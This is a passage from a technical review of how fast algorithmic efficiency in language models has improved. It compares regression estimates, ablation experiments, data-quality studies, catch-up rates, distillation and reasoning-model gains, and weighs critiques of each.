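Over the same period, Ho and colleagues put the growth in physical training compute at about a million-fold. Multiplying this by 22,000 gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. The million-fold figure is loose, because the six-month doubling time they cite would give about 260,000-fold over nine years, and a chart in the same paper shows 17 million-fold. The conclusion that physical compute contributed more than algorithmic progress holds for all three figures, with compute making up 56% to 62% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

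Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predictions from one model to a later one between scale and better methods. Larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the gains and better methods for 5–40%. Better methods contributed a smaller share in later comparisons, falling from about 32% between a recurrent network from 2012 and a transformer from 2018 to about 7% between that transformer and GPT-3. These shares use the preferred formula's point estimates, and the researchers present them only as illustrations.

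A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that methods improved more slowly, because spending on compute rose sharply at the same time. To test whether the pace changed, the researchers estimated separate rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was slightly faster after the cutoff in every case, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They acknowledge that the test is too weak to rule out smaller changes.

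Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, introduced in 2017, had a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 4.3 to 34.5. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate. They also estimated the gain from replacing the scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues with that of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their preprint estimates were 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM, but the published version lowered these to 1.25 and 1.6.

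### Why the data identify the rate poorly

Ho and colleagues list among their limitations that compute and methods improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An example more extreme than the real data shows why. Suppose every developer used ten times as much data each year as the year before, and the loss fell steadily. One formula could attribute the whole improvement to data and another could attribute much of it to better methods, and both would fit perfectly. Adding more models with the same pattern would not help show which formula was right.

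The regression can separate them only by using variation that breaks the pattern, such as large and small models from the same year. If the larger ones predict text only slightly better, extra data must help little, and better methods must explain most of the improvement over time. This reasoning works only if the developers of the large and small models had equally good methods, an assumption built into the formula.

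*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens when the assumption fails. Developers learn how good their methods are from small experiments and then decide how much compute to buy. A model's size may therefore depend on the quality of its methods, which the regression can't account for.

If one company's methods are good enough to train the leading model on a modest amount of data, a rival with worse methods might need ten times as much data to match it. The regression would then contain two models from the same year with the same loss but very different amounts of data, so data would appear to have almost no effect on loss. The estimate of β would be too low, and since the rate of progress is β_year/β, the estimate of that rate would be too high.

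The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress is too low.

To make this precise, Whitfill simplified the formula to its data term and took logarithms:

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

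The new term ε is the amount by which a developer's methods are better or worse than the trend for that year. Leaving it out, as Ho and colleagues did, changes the estimate of β in a large sample to:

estimated β = β × (1 + Cov(ln D, ε) / V)

Cov(ln D, ε) is the covariance between dataset size and method quality, and V is the variance of ln D around its trend over time. When dataset size closely follows that trend, V is small, and a given correlation between dataset size and method quality can cause a larger error in the estimated rate of progress. Under mild conditions, this error has the opposite sign to the covariance.

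Whitfill then simulated the effect with the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. In the simulation, the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when dataset size and method quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These results depend on an assumption about how much developers differ in quality, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously.

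### Could the estimate be nine times too high?

The direction of the bias in the real data is unknown, but Whitfill offers one clue from training experiments, where researchers hold the methods fixed, so differences in quality can't distort β. These experiments give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' preprint. If β should be nine times larger and β_year is right, true growth would be nine times slower, with a doubling time of six years instead of eight months and a yearly gain of about 12% instead of threefold. With the published β of 0.030, the same argument would make growth 12 times slower.

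Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap themselves, and pointed out that most of their models lie in a range of compute where a low and a high exponent give similar slopes, so the two can't easily be told apart from the data.

Another possible reason is that the preferred formula omits E, the floor that the loss approaches. The 0.37 describes how quickly the loss falls toward that floor, and fitting a formula without one tends to give a smaller exponent. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding E left their exponents almost unchanged. That check is weak, though, since their fit put E at zero for WikiText-103, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every word of Wikipedia with certainty.

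The direct comparisons are also evidence against the full correction. They do not rely on an estimate of β, and they show the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halving every 12 to 17 months. That is slower than the headline rate but several times faster than the halving every six years that the full correction implies. Whitfill's argument therefore makes a yearly gain well below 3× plausible but does not establish one as low as 12%. The published interval does not cover this risk, because it reflects the limited sample and the choice among formulas, all of which leave out differences between developers.

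In the Epoch AI essay, Ho called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" but still thinks that efficiency improves several times over each year, mainly because different methods, including some applied to newer models, are all consistent with such rates. Ho's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, though this includes gains from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Whitfill argues that nearly all estimates from published models share the same weakness, which makes the agreement among methods less reassuring.

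Whitfill suggests two remedies. Researchers could look for events that change how much compute a developer uses without changing the quality of its methods, or they could run experiments in which they set the compute or the methods. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argued for the second approach in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, though they still used a continuous growth rate of 1.1, or 3× a year, in one of the article's calculations.

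## Testing the estimate with training experiments

By training models themselves, researchers can measure, at least at small scale, how well an old method would have done with more compute, which they would have to guess if they relied on published models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had calculated and tried to explain it as the combined effect of individual inventions.

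The paper appeared in November 2025, and the team revised it a year later. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in the first version but 3,360-fold in the revised one, because they roughly halved their estimate of what the transformer contributed.

### Reverting one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a system, or swap it for an older one, and measure how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and reverted its parts one by one, trying several learning rates each time. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all the versions could reach.

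| Newer component | What it replaces | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each layer's calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for correcting the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

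The combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a "retro" transformer with four parts reverted to roughly their 2017 form. The separate gains for those parts multiply to 3.55×, but the modern transformer was only 1.33× more efficient than the retro one. When the team included the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the separate estimates predicted a gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The team suggests that the parts of a model depend on one another, so an old part might do worse in a modern model than it did in an old one. Swapping parts one at a time would then exaggerate the value of each.

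The size of the shortfall depends on how one measures it. The figures of 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to many training runs. Individual runs give 2.7× for the modern transformer over the retro one and 5.9× for the modern transformer over the LSTM. In those runs, the gains from the post-2017 improvements come much closer to multiplying. By either method, the combined gain from everything the team tested is less than a factor of 10 at this scale.

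They used published estimates for changes they couldn't test. In the first version, these were about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs (which send each token through only a few of a network's many sub-networks), 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens). The total was about 60×, several hundred times smaller than 22,000×.

### A gain that grows with compute

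The team then trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from each loss and fitted a power law to the result, the "excess loss". Excess loss scaled as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for the modern transformer. The retro transformer improved at almost the same rate as the modern one, so the steeper slope came from the switch to transformers rather than from later refinements.

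Different exponents make the compute-equivalent gain a function of scale. Suppose the old method uses compute C and the new method uses compute K:

old method: excess loss = a × C^(−p)

new method: excess loss = b × K^(−q)

To find how much compute the new method needs for the same result, set the two losses equal and solve for K. The gain is then:

gain = C / K = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, as the usual definition of effective compute assumes. If p is 0.07 and q is 0.09, the exponent is 1 − 0.07/0.09, or 0.22, and each tenfold rise in the old method's compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.22, or about 1.67. A gain of 6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP would become 10 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and almost 130 at 10²² FLOP. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured, each tenfold rise multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

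In this formula, C is the old method's compute. In the example, a tenfold rise in the old method's compute matches only a sixfold rise in the new method's. For the same two curves, the gain therefore grows 1.67-fold per tenfold rise in the old method's compute, but 1.93-fold per tenfold rise in the new method's.

### Splitting compute between model size and data

Switching from the scaling advice of Kaplan and colleagues to that of Hoffmann and colleagues also brings larger compute savings at larger scales, for a different reason. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the earlier advice, assuming that the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is correct.

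The earlier advice adds data more slowly as compute grows, so models trained according to it become increasingly short of data. The two ways of splitting compute give similar results in the range of compute that Kaplan and colleagues studied, and the gain from switching is larger at compute levels below and above that range. The gain reaches 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and stays below 10× for most of the range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of no more than 1.6× for the models they considered.

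### The reconstructed total

To rebuild the gain up to 2023, the team extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and multiplied the parts:

| Part | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (with the earlier scaling advice) | 725× | 352× |
| Earlier to later scaling advice | 3.7× | 3.7× |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 3,360× |
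| Share of the total from the two scale-dependent changes (logarithmic) | 89% | 88% |
| Factor still missing from 22,000× | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The 88% is ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360). The revised total is a gain of 2.1× a year over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.2× in the first version. The missing factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenizers or many small inventions. The published estimates of 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers would account for most of it if they could simply be multiplied together, but the ablations give reason to doubt that.

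In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that the LSTM runs in the first version all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate the LSTM curve by five orders of magnitude or more. They also fitted their power laws only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, which leaves about one order of magnitude to determine the LSTM's exponent. Small errors in that exponent greatly change the estimated gain. If it were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the gain would grow 14-fold over six orders of magnitude instead of 48-fold.

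The revised paper's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485× to 35,860× in one case and from 17× to 2.16 million× in another. The central figure of 3,360× is therefore about as uncertain as the estimate it is supposed to explain. Even a match with 22,000× would not have proved much, because that number was itself an extrapolation.

The LSTMs may also have performed below their potential. Removing dropout, which earlier researchers used to stop models from memorising small datasets, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Their transformer results are better supported, because the exponent agrees with the one from an earlier study that used the same tokenizer and similar data.

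Other estimates of the transformer's advantage don't agree well with 352×. Ho and colleagues' regression gave 9.6× even at 10²⁵ FLOP, almost a thousand times the compute at which the MIT team estimated 352×. The training runs are good evidence that the advantage grows with scale over the range they cover, but much weaker evidence of how large it becomes in models the size of today's.

### A second set of small experiments

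*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also sorted inventions by whether their benefit depends on compute. An invention is "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and "compute-dependent" if most of its benefit appears only at high compute.

They first estimated gains from published results. In English-to-French translation, the best earlier system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 23×. A second comparison, with a group of convolutional networks, gave 52×. They concluded that the transformer, which they class as compute-dependent, gives a gain of 20–50×. Their estimates for two compute-independent inventions, rotary encoding and layer normalisation (a way of rescaling values inside the network), were only about 1.7× each.

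They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention saves time by making better use of a chip's memory, without reducing the number of operations. Multi-query and sparse attention simplify how a transformer compares tokens with one another. Sanderson and colleagues take the results as support for their scheme because multi-query and sparse attention hurt the small model but did almost no harm to the larger one.

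The results fit the scheme less well than that. The supposedly compute-independent gains shrank considerably when the model doubled in size. In the larger model, both simplified forms of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1. Comparing two sizes so close together is in any case weak evidence about frontier models. The combined gains were within about 6% of the product of the separate gains, so the large shortfall the MIT team found may not be general.

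### Why the reference algorithm matters

When an algorithm's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that all have the same design, so nothing new is invented after the first year. Only their training compute changes, growing each year in line with that of leading models. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, because larger models benefit more from the transformer's steeper scaling curve. Their gain over dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at 2×, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

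The estimated rate of zero against dense transformers depends on mixture-of-experts designs saving the same factor of compute at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, cites two later studies that contradict this assumption. Both found that the gain rose with compute. One estimated a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimated 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. The rate against dense transformers is therefore probably above zero, but it can still differ greatly from the rate against LSTMs.

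An effective-compute figure based on LSTMs can be a correct estimate of how much compute an LSTM would need, but its growth does not represent a steady supply of new ideas that would continue if compute stopped growing. Using the first version's numbers, Forethought compares an efficiency gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, while compute was growing, with a gain of 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, and most of the 155× comes from the single switch to transformers. This dependence on growing compute matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips.

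Scale dependence also makes inventions harder to recognise. A laboratory that tested the transformer only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a six- to eightfold gain, and might have guessed that the gain would be the same at larger scales. Developers with small budgets also benefit less from the same invention than those with large budgets.

### Better data as a rival explanation

None of these experiments varied the training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) argues that most of the gains came from changes in that data. Millidge compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs far better. Its developers used more data, which accounts for some of the difference. They also chose data much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test, including large amounts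 of synthetic mathematics and code.

Millidge cites spending on training data as further evidence, estimating that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, each have annual revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from AI laboratories. But the essay contains no measurements, and Millidge describes its evidence as "theoretically just vibes." It proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute to see where the gains come from.

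Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of it. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, choosing the best model size for each budget.

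They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvements in data gave a gain of 12.0×, or 1.51× a year, and six years of improvements in recipes gave a gain of 3.7×, or 1.24× a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

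Switching the recipe and the data together gave a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× were independent, they would multiply to 44×. Measured in compute, then, they overlap a great deal, and the split between them is less clean than it looks. Patel and Han call the two kinds of gain mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but that analysis covers a single compute budget, with one training run per combination.

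The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with English multiple-choice questions. A coding test could have ranked the collections differently. The recipes may also not have been tuned equally well, because OLMo 2 came with its developers' recommended learning rates for small models, while Patel and Han had to estimate suitable rates for the others.

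The advantage of better data may shrink in larger models. Poor text wastes a small model's limited capacity, but a large model can absorb it along with the good text. Strict filtering may also force a large model to train on the same text many times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. But a comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found differences of up to 3× between most common web datasets and claimed 10× for the best one. Careful selection therefore still helped at a thousand times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs.

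The gain from better recipes may also exceed 3.7×. Many of these recipes keep training stable or fit larger models into memory, which lets developers use more compute. An experiment that compares small models at equal compute doesn't measure this benefit.

### Loss, benchmarks and what each explanation covers

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. The MIT team was explaining a gain in text prediction, most of which came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Patel and Han measured performance on questions and started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Both studies found that refinements to the transformer since about 2018 are worth only a small factor at low compute: 1.3× to 2.7× for the four parts the MIT team reverted, and 3.7× for the fuller set of changes in Patel and Han's recipes.

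Training data chosen to improve a model's answers to exam questions may not improve its predictions of Wikipedia text. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would predict obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3 would. Better data could therefore explain much of the progress on benchmarks but little of the 22,000× figure, which Ho and colleagues derived from perplexity.

Epoch AI adds that some gains that appear to come from better data come from uncounted compute. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho thinks better data and scale dependence both matter but is not convinced that either fully explains the fast rates. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found rapid gains,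 and scale dependence can't explain why capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories:

- **Changes to the learning algorithm.** Byrnes credits these with less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the transformer itself and the corrected scaling advice.
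- **Methods that make long inputs practical.** These are probably important, but Byrnes found no good way to put a number on them.
- **Engineering for particular hardware.** This can save a lot of money, but it has a ceiling, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- **Better data**, including distillation and work by paid experts.
- **New abilities**, such as step-by-step reasoning and handling images, which don't translate well into an efficiency factor.

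Gains from hardware engineering are easy to count twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more of them, and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get back to 60%. They might report a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but the company is using its chips no more efficiently than before the purchase, and the growth in compute already includes the whole improvement. Byrnes suspects that errors like this inflate the estimate of about 4× a year that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in 2025.

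As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that 6× of this could come from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from hardware engineering and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, together by 40×, or 1.7× a year. That is close to the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured seven months later, but Byrnes chose the four factors by judgement so that they would multiply to 600.

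## Estimates from models released since 2023

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023, a year before the first reasoning models. Estimates that include newer models range from about 3× to 60× a year, although they use many of the same models and rely heavily on Epoch AI's compute figures. Some of the spread is noise, and the rest arises because researchers ask different questions and omit different costs.

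### A line through the cheapest models

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives the highest estimate. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a chosen score, it finds the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. It then fits a straight line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, to estimate how much the compute needed falls each year.

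Scher did this for scores from 5 to 60 in steps of five. The yearly reductions ranged from 2.1× at a score of 50 to about 30,000× at 45. The median was 16×, so the compute needed fell by half about every three months. Scher also calculated an average of 57× using subjective weights, leaving out scores of 50 and above because the line for each of those scores had only two models.

Most of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the line at 45. Without it, the same weights give about 25×. The line starts in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

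One reader objected that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. Without Grok 3, the line at 45 still showed a reduction of more than 3,000-fold a year. The reader withdrew the claim but still distrusted a method that could produce both 2× and 30,000×. By then the two disagreed less about the rate itself, with Scher forecasting a 20-fold reduction for the year to September 2026 and the reader about 13-fold.

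Other features of the data probably push the estimate up. GPT-4, with a score of 21.5, is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate. The lines for the lowest scores therefore start with a model that was far more capable, and used more compute, than those scores required. Choosing the model that used the least compute at each date also tends to select models whose compute is underestimated. An early version of the analysis gave 200× because of a couple of such errors.

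### Yearly rates from short intervals

The lines at high scores cover only weeks or months, and converting such short periods into yearly rates can give absurd results. For two models of equal capability, the conversion is:

yearly gain = (older model's compute / newer model's compute)^(12 / months between them)

Annualizing a fivefold compute saving within a month, as with GPT-5 and Grok 4, gives a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million×. If OpenAI had released the same model six months after Grok 4, the yearly gain would have been 25×, and after a year it would have been 5×. Annualizing also magnifies errors in the compute estimates. With the actual one-month gap, if GPT-5 had used 2.5 times less compute than Grok 4 instead of 5 times less, the yearly gain would have been about 60,000×.

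A month's gap between two companies' releases is weak evidence of how fast methods improve, because the companies may have had different methods all along. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the line at 50 gave a yearly gain of 26 quadrillion-fold.

### How much a score rises with compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives three main estimates of about 6×, 10× and 20× a year. The 10× estimate comes from lines much like Scher's, drawn within narrow bands of a capability score that the team derived from many benchmarks. It is the median across ten overlapping bands, which gave reductions between 2× and 400×. The team considered this approach less reliable than its main one.

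For the main estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a formula that relates a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, the team used three families of Meta models. The models in a family share the same methods and data, so compute should explain most of the differences between them. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

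The 20× comes from a single regression of capability on compute and release date. The team also tried estimating k from all models with known compute, without considering their dates:

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× |
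| All models, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× |
| Regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× |

The paper rounds its larger gains to one significant figure, and the last k is calculated from the other two numbers. Most of the disagreement is about k. If extra compute adds little capability, k is small and better methods must explain more of the progress. With b rising by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.12 gives a gain of 12×, and a k of 0.22 gives 3.9×.

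The last two rows differ so much because compute and methods improved together, the same problem that affected the earlier regression on text prediction. A fit that ignores dates counts some of the benefit of better methods as a benefit of compute, which makes k too large and the gain too small. A fit that includes dates has to separate two closely related trends. Using model families avoids this problem and, at least in the estimate of k, the bias that Whitfill described. But the three families contain only twelve models, all from one company, and the team could not explain why the estimate from Llama 3.1 was so different.

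Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a similar method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with time horizon as the measure of capability. In round figures, time horizons had doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, time horizon was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.454. At that exponent, a 3.3-fold rise requires about 14 times as much effective compute. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

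Their estimate is also 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. Unlike Ho and colleagues' figure of 3×, it includes some gains from post-training. The agreement between the two is weak confirmation, because the exponent comes from just two model families and the researchers inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores.

### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

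Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This rate affects how soon smaller companies, or people with harmful aims, could afford to reproduce what the leading models can do. Forecasts of AI systems speeding up AI research require a different rate, which is how fast better methods would improve the best models if compute stopped growing.

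Catch-up progress may well be faster than frontier progress. Followers know that a result is possible, and they may also know how the leader achieved it or be able to train on the leader's outputs. But if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns for the most advanced models, a better method could save more compute at the frontier than it does for followers. Frontier progress is also harder to measure, because nobody trains models with old methods at today's scale.

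The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closer to measuring progress at the frontier, because it tracks b among models that set capability records. Those models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, while b rose by about 0.3, so better methods and data account for roughly half of the improvement and more compute for the rest. The central estimate rises from 6× to 9× a year if it instead tracks the models with the highest b at each date, including small and efficient ones.

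### Distillation and uncounted compute

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". According to an article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind, this uses compute in three steps: training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student. Estimates of a model's training compute usually include only the last step. DistilBERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute, would therefore appear on a chart as an efficiency gain of about 33×, although training both models took more compute than training BERT alone.

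Training on text that another model has written causes a similar problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating such text with GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as the model's pre-training. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of its estimates, which are the main input to most of the studies above.

Whether to count the teacher model's training compute depends on the question. Scher deliberately included distilled models because followers will normally be able to learn from existing models. Including them is reasonable when measuring catch-up progress, as long as the leaders don't restrict access to their models, but misleading when measuring frontier progress. As the Epoch AI essay points out, a company whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to match that model with less compute, but that doesn't give it a better model for another 10²⁵ FLOP.

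Distillation might explain much of the difference between estimates, but there isn't enough data to tell. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate, and including them lowers the estimate only from 6× to 5×. But developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so some of the remaining models may be distilled too.

### Post-training and reasoning models

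Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and their developers improve this ability with reinforcement learning after pre-training. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pre-training compute would give the same improvement. They compared GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, assuming that o1 was built on GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

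Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to score 77%, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9×. Estimates for other tests and models, including Anthropic's Claude, ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

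Part of this gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking, which increased the model's output 10- to 20-fold. Comparisons based only on training compute leave out this extra compute.

Two of Alibaba's models show that a model that takes much less compute to train can be more expensive to run. Scher calculated that Qwen3-30B-A3B used one-eleventh of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and still outperformed it. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 46× a year. But the newer model generated about seven times as much text on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and Scher estimated that running them cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. The newer model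 saves a lot of money for someone who trains a model once and uses it a few times, but it could be more expensive overall for a company answering millions of questions.

The tenfold gain from reasoning is also a one-time step, so its effect on an estimated yearly rate depends on how many years the estimate covers. If pre-training gives a threefold gain each year, including the reasoning step raises the average yearly gain to 30× over a one-year period and to about 6.5× over a three-year period. Studies that cover only the past two or three years would therefore give higher rates than studies that cover a decade, even if pre-training improved at the same pace throughout.

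Reasoning helps more with some tasks than others. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and very little on tests of creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. The gains were largest in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers during training. Such areas are also common in benchmarks, so the tenfold figure probably overstates the gain on ordinary work. Progress on benchmarks did accelerate substantially. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

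### Lower estimates and a best guess

Researchers who hold more conditions fixed tend to find slower progress. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. When they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the contribution of cheaper hardware, better algorithms accounted for about 3× a year. The older figure of 3× is for training models rather than running them, so the match may be a coincidence.

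*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives an even lower estimate. It analyses a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, with everyone using the same training data and the same eight chips. Compared with GPT-2 methods from 2019, the compute needed had fallen about 30-fold in seven years, or 1.6× a year. Including a rough tenfold gain from better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2× a year.

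Gundlach used AI models to estimate the compute of each entry, and the contest rewards tricks that may work only at its small scale. The contest also excludes post-training, distillation and any method that helps only large models, so progress in the models that companies sell could be much faster than the low rate measured here. Still, the low rate suggests that improvements to the basic training of a small model account for only a small part of that progress.

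Ho, who worked on both the 2024 regression and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, surveyed the evidence in the Epoch AI essay in February 2026. The essay includes a comparison of two models that avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2–5× a year. Ho's best guess, which also covers post-training, is higher, at about 10× a year.

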